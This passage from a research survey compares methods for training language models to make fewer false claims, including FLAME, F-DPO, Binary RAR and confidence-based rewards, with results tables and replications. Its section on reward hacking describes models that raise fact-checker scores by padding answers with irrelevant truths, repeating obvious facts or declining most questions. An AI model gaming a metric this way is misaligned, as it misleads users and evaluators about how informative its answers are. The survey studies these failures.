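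| Ordinary SFT, factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, both kinds of pair | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME's SFT, ordinary DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
| FLAME (both stages) | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME raised precision by 5.6 points over ordinary training, with slightly more correct claims, 6.5 fewer incorrect ones and almost no change in helpfulness. It reduced the loss of precision from chatbot training but did not prevent it. The average biography still contained more false claims than true ones, and none of the models trained as chatbots matched the precision of the pre-trained model, although the pre-trained model also wrote much less.

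FLAME's SFT stage alone was more precise than the full method. The DPO stage added 6 correct claims and 9 incorrect ones per biography, but it also led to a much higher win rate. Training only on factuality pairs, which Lin and colleagues compare to FactTune, also gave fairly high precision, but the judge preferred that model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

Most of the gain on biographies came from the change to SFT, which raised precision from 42.3% to 46.3% even with ordinary DPO. On other prompts, the factuality pairs mattered more than the new SFT. On the factual AlpacaEval questions, the new SFT raised precision from 41.6% to 43.9%, and adding the factuality pairs raised it to 48.7%. On FAVA, a mixed set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts, the new SFT raised precision from 52.9% to 55.0%, and the factuality pairs raised it to 58.9%. Correct claims outnumbered incorrect ones on FAVA by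 29.0 to 22.2.

In Lin and colleagues' test, classifying prompts improved both precision and helpfulness in SFT, but in DPO it mainly protected helpfulness. These results are more mixed than their description of classification as the key to factual training suggests. When SFT instead used a mix of human and model answers for every prompt, precision was 48.4% rather than 49.5%. In DPO on models that started from ordinary SFT, using factuality pairs for every prompt raised precision from 45.0% to 46.8% but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

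Using separate pairs for helpfulness and factuality made little difference. When Lin and colleagues instead ranked answers by a weighted sum of the two scores, precision was 45.1% and the win rate 50.1%, close to the results for separate pairs from the same starting point. Precision fell to 42.9% when they tried to skip sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course.", probably because the model was poor at recognising such sentences.

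### A rebuild of FLAME in 2026

Lin and colleagues did not release their code, reward models or trained models. Amatya and colleagues therefore rebuilt the whole procedure on Llama-2 70B. The first number in each cell is the published result and the second is theirs:

| Model | Biographies | Factual AlpacaEval questions | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 / 53.9 | 38.6 / 44.3 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 27.1 / 26.1 |
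| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 / 51.6 | 41.6 / 43.7 | 52.9 / 51.5 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 / 54.6 | 41.4 / 45.5 | 54.2 / 54.2 | 29.1 / 19.3 |
| FLAME | 47.9 / 54.2 | 48.7 / 46.2 | 58.9 / 50.9 | 51.2 / 37.7 |

In this rebuild, FLAME again beat ordinary training on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. It gained 2.5 points on the factual AlpacaEval questions and nothing on FAVA. The results differed more on helpfulness. The judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time, or 38.6% after a correction for length, so the added precision came with a clear loss of helpfulness.

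In the rebuild, ordinary DPO lowered biography precision by 2.3 points, close to the published 2.4, which supports the claim that rewarding helpfulness adds errors. Replacing the human answers in SFT raised precision by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the original, which gives little support to the idea that unfamiliar facts in human answers are a major cause of false claims. That replacement also accounts for much of the lost helpfulness, since the win rate after SFT fell from 26.1% to 19.3%.

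Amatya and colleagues' setup differed from the original in several ways, so their result does not decisively refute Lin and colleagues' findings. They had to substitute their own reward models for both helpfulness and factuality, and they used an openly available search program. The original judge had been retired, so they used a newer version of GPT-4. They also left out some SFT examples that Lin and colleagues had used to teach the FLAME model to judge answers. They trained each model only once, so they can't say which of these changes, if any, caused the lower win rate.

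### Correcting ordinary preference pairs

FLAME leaves the helpfulness pairs unchanged and adds factuality pairs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the ordinary pairs. Its method, F-DPO, addresses cases in which a judge preferred a confident falsehood to a plain correct answer, such as choosing a polished answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital over "Canberra".

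F-DPO starts with a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. It swaps the preferred and rejected answers only if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. The final set of 45,000 pairs also includes synthetic ones, made by having a language model insert errors into correct answers.

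F-DPO also changes the loss. In the notation used above for DPO, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ is normally 100. Its effect is to keep training on such pairs long after ordinary DPO would have moved on. With $\beta$ at 0.1, once the difference between the log-probability ratios reaches 50, a pair's weight in the gradient is only 0.007 in ordinary DPO but still 0.993 in F-DPO.

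Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, so the problem that Lin and colleagues found in Llama-2 also appears in newer models. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. In the best-known result, for Qwen3-8B, the rate was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Swapping labels without the penalty gave 28.0%, and the penalty without swapping gave 15.0%, so most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the penalty. One model, Gemma-2-2B, still had a higher rate after F-DPO than before training, 11.6% compared with 9.8%.

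These hallucination rates measure whole answers instead of individual claims. GPT-4o-mini also both labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect biases in its labelling. On AlpacaEval, where few answers counted as hallucinations before training, the gains were small or absent, and Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, provides better evidence because its multiple-choice version needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer on 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

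## Do models become more accurate, or learn to satisfy the fact-checker?

FactTune, FLAME and F-DPO all train on the verdicts of an automatic checker, and most of the evidence for them comes from similar checkers. A model can raise its score from a checker without informing the reader any better, which researchers call reward hacking. When the score measures factual precision, the model can do this by saying less, repeating safe claims or adding true statements that don't answer the question.

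### Easy ways to a high score

Leaving out doubtful claims is useful, but a model can take it too far. KnowRL, a 2026 reinforcement learning method for short factual questions, is an extreme case. Its developers measure accuracy only on the questions the model tries to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 hard questions and found that this score had risen from 2.0% to 5.7%, as the developers reported. But the model now declined 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

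Repetition also raises FActScore. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the small open model Mistral-7B to fill biographies with obvious or repeated facts. For example, a footballer "is a professional football player", "is part of a football squad" and "is a player in a football league". The model's normal biographies scored 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious facts.

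Jiang and colleagues propose Core, which filters the claims before the checker scores them. It selects the most informative set in which no claim implies another. A claim's informativeness is $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability given only truisms such as "this person exists". With the filter, the normal biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%, while GPT-2's obvious facts scored under 1%. Jiang and colleagues trained these models to exploit FActScore, so their results show that this is easy to do, but not that factuality training leads models to do it.

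Some answers included true but irrelevant facts even though no one had intended this. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

### Adding relevance to the reward

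Chen and colleagues designed the online reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to discourage both short answers and irrelevant ones. For an answer with $S$ correct claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu w.$$

Here $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control the bonuses for detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main version has no separate bonus for detail ($\lambda = 0$) and sets $\mu$ to 0.1.

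The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with one correct claim and no errors scores 0.50, compared with 0.98 for an answer with fifty correct claims and no errors.

The reward does not prevent padding. An answer with 20 correct claims out of 25 scores 20/26, or 0.77, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 30/36, or 0.83. This gain of 0.06 is less than the relevance bonus of 0.1, so it does not make up for losing the bonus. But an answer that would have lost the comparison anyway gets no bonus, so padding raises its score. And if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the ten extra claims add another 0.04 through the detail term, which is just enough to offset a lost bonus.

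GRPO then compares each answer's score with the average for its group, which here has four answers. Suppose the focused answer above earns the bonus and scores 0.87, the padded one scores 0.83 without it, and two weaker answers score 0.70 and 0.60. The average is 0.75, so the four answers receive +0.12, +0.08, −0.05 and −0.15. Training makes every token of the focused and padded answers more likely, though it reinforces the padded answer less, and makes every token of the two weaker answers less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can go.

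Chen and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first used SFT on 3,000 questions to teach the model to reason before answering, then trained it with DPO or GRPO on about 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | What it rewards | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
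|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | Precision | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, DPO | Precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, GRPO | Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, GRPO | Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, GRPO (main version) | Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, GRPO | All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, GRPO | All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

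When the reward covered precision and detail but not relevance, the model achieved the highest precision of all and made many more correct claims, but it also had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general truths that had little to do with the question. Reporting the number of correct claims alongside precision therefore helps identify answers that are too short, but not answers full of irrelevant facts.

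The main GRPO version had almost the same precision as DPO and a win rate nearly 17 points higher. Most of the difference in win rate probably comes from the relevance bonus, because the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone. When GRPO also rewarded only precision, its win rate was less than 6 points above DPO's.

Chen and colleagues used different models to run VeriScore in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the model they trained had merely learned to satisfy one checker. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, and no human checked the answers.

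### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"), which gives no partial credit. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. Padding an error-free answer can't raise its reward, which is already at the maximum, and each added claim could introduce an error.

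The model may learn to avoid errors by saying too little. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of having no errors, while one with 10 claims has a 60% chance. "I don't know" always earns the full reward. Only a penalty for diverging from the starting model keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model wrote short answers with little content.

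With a suitable penalty, the average share of incorrect claims made by Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, fell from 61.9% to 37.5% on two sets of long answers. This is the 39.3% relative reduction in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, but according to the results table those figures are for biographies alone. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

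A continuous reward based on VeriScore did nearly as well on accuracy, with 40.6% of claims incorrect, but it reduced helpfulness much more. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the continuous reward, and to 53.9 with Binary RAR. That version of the reward apparently had no relevance bonus, so the comparison doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than the full reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

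Later results were less favourable. *Only Say What You Know* tested both Binary RAR and the continuous reward on several models, using F1@K, which combines precision with coverage. On Qwen3-8B, the average over five benchmarks was 65.6 before training, 65.8 with Binary RAR and 65.2 with the continuous reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The starting model mattered far more than the choice of reward.

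Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward that requires every sentence to be supported. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The score for how much the answers covered of what the questions called for also fell, from 45.9% before training to 33.4%.

### Five methods on one model

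Developers usually test their own method on their own choice of model and questions. Besides rebuilding FLAME at its original size, Amatya and colleagues trained five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same tests. The five were FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the online method of Chen and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO) and FAITH, another 2026 method developed on short questions. FAITH adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. These are the results on 490 biographies, scored with VeriScore:

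| Method | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method significantly improved ordinary precision, and KnowRL significantly lowered it. Only two gains were significant, both measured after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision rose, but this means little because its average "biography" was three words long. FactGRPO's F1@K rose from 32.5% to 34.2% with $K$ at 20, but the gain was not significant with $K$ at 23. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. The other three methods stayed within two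 points of the untrained model.

About two-fifths of the biographies from the methods that produced long answers contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Amatya and colleagues trained that model in a first run without the relevance bonus, but a second run with the bonus gave similar results overall.

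They conclude that the model can hack the reward by adding irrelevant claims. The reward did rise with the number of such claims, which gave the model an incentive to add them, but it is less clear that training taught it to do so. Removing irrelevant claims from biographies lowered precision by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and by 6.8 points for the untrained model. On factual questions from AlpacaEval, the drop was larger for FactGRPO (15.3 points) than for the untrained model (12.7 points).

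The choice of evidence affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

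Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so it probably underestimates precision. They also agreed with only 55% of the removals made by the model that flagged irrelevant claims, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the table suggests.

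This comparison tests some methods less well than others. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, training small adapters (sets of added weights) instead of updating the whole model. They ran FactGRPO for 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, so its result is weak evidence about the full method. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers, but here the answers came from Llama-2 70B. FactTune was not among the five methods tested.

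One clear success in the same study was the FactAlign model that Huang and Chen had released. On 190 questions, its precision was 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the Llama-3-8B model it started from. It made more correct claims per answer (32.4 versus 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 versus 14.7). When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model with FactAlign but without the general preference data, its F1@100 fell.

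### Rewarding confidence and coverage

A model that can tell which of its claims are doubtful could leave those out and keep the rest. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, before it writes the answer. They first use DPO on pairs of lists that contain the same claims but different confidences. GRPO then rewards the claims themselves with

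$$R = \sum_k (z_k - 0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. A list that fails a separate check for relevance gets −1. Users can also set a minimum confidence for the claims in the final answer.

Liu and Wang train confidence and correctness separately because rewarding them together made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidences above 0.9. Even with separate training, the confidences are only a rough guide to correctness. A correct claim in the model's biographies gets higher confidence than an incorrect one about 68% of the time.

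On biographies, the method raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.7% to 65.9%. Liu and Wang report this as a 39.9% relative improvement over the online method of Chen and colleagues, which reached 47.1%. However, they took the 47.1% from the earlier paper, in which the same model scored 25.9% before training. Each method gained 20 or 21 points in its own team's tests, so these figures don't show which is better.

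Wang and colleagues reward coverage directly. For each question, language models list the key points that a good answer should include. The reward weights full support for every sentence at 0.5, coverage of the key points at 0.4 and a judge's preference at 0.1. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to 27.3% and coverage from 45.9% to 49.9%. The all-or-nothing reward increased support much more, but it made answers less complete. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 54.6% but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) also found reward hacking when training rewarded only coverage. To address this, it adds a form of precision that requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary.

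### What developers report

At least one developer has used claim-level rewards in a model it released. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, reports that an earlier version was trained on checklists of what a good answer should contain. As its scores levelled off, the model began adding rarer clinical details to raise them slightly, which increased the risk of false claims. Training for the new version therefore adds a second reward, for which a small model extracts atomic claims and a search agent checks them against clinical guidelines and other medical sources.

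One training step can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. This cuts the number of searches by about 85%, but the system can mistakenly reuse a verdict when two claims differ only slightly in a drug dose. The developers try to correct these errors in a later step.

OpenAI reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" in the system card for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real ChatGPT use, puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The average number of correct claims per response also fell slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. The chart doesn't cover training methods,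 so it isn't evidence for claim-level rewards in particular.
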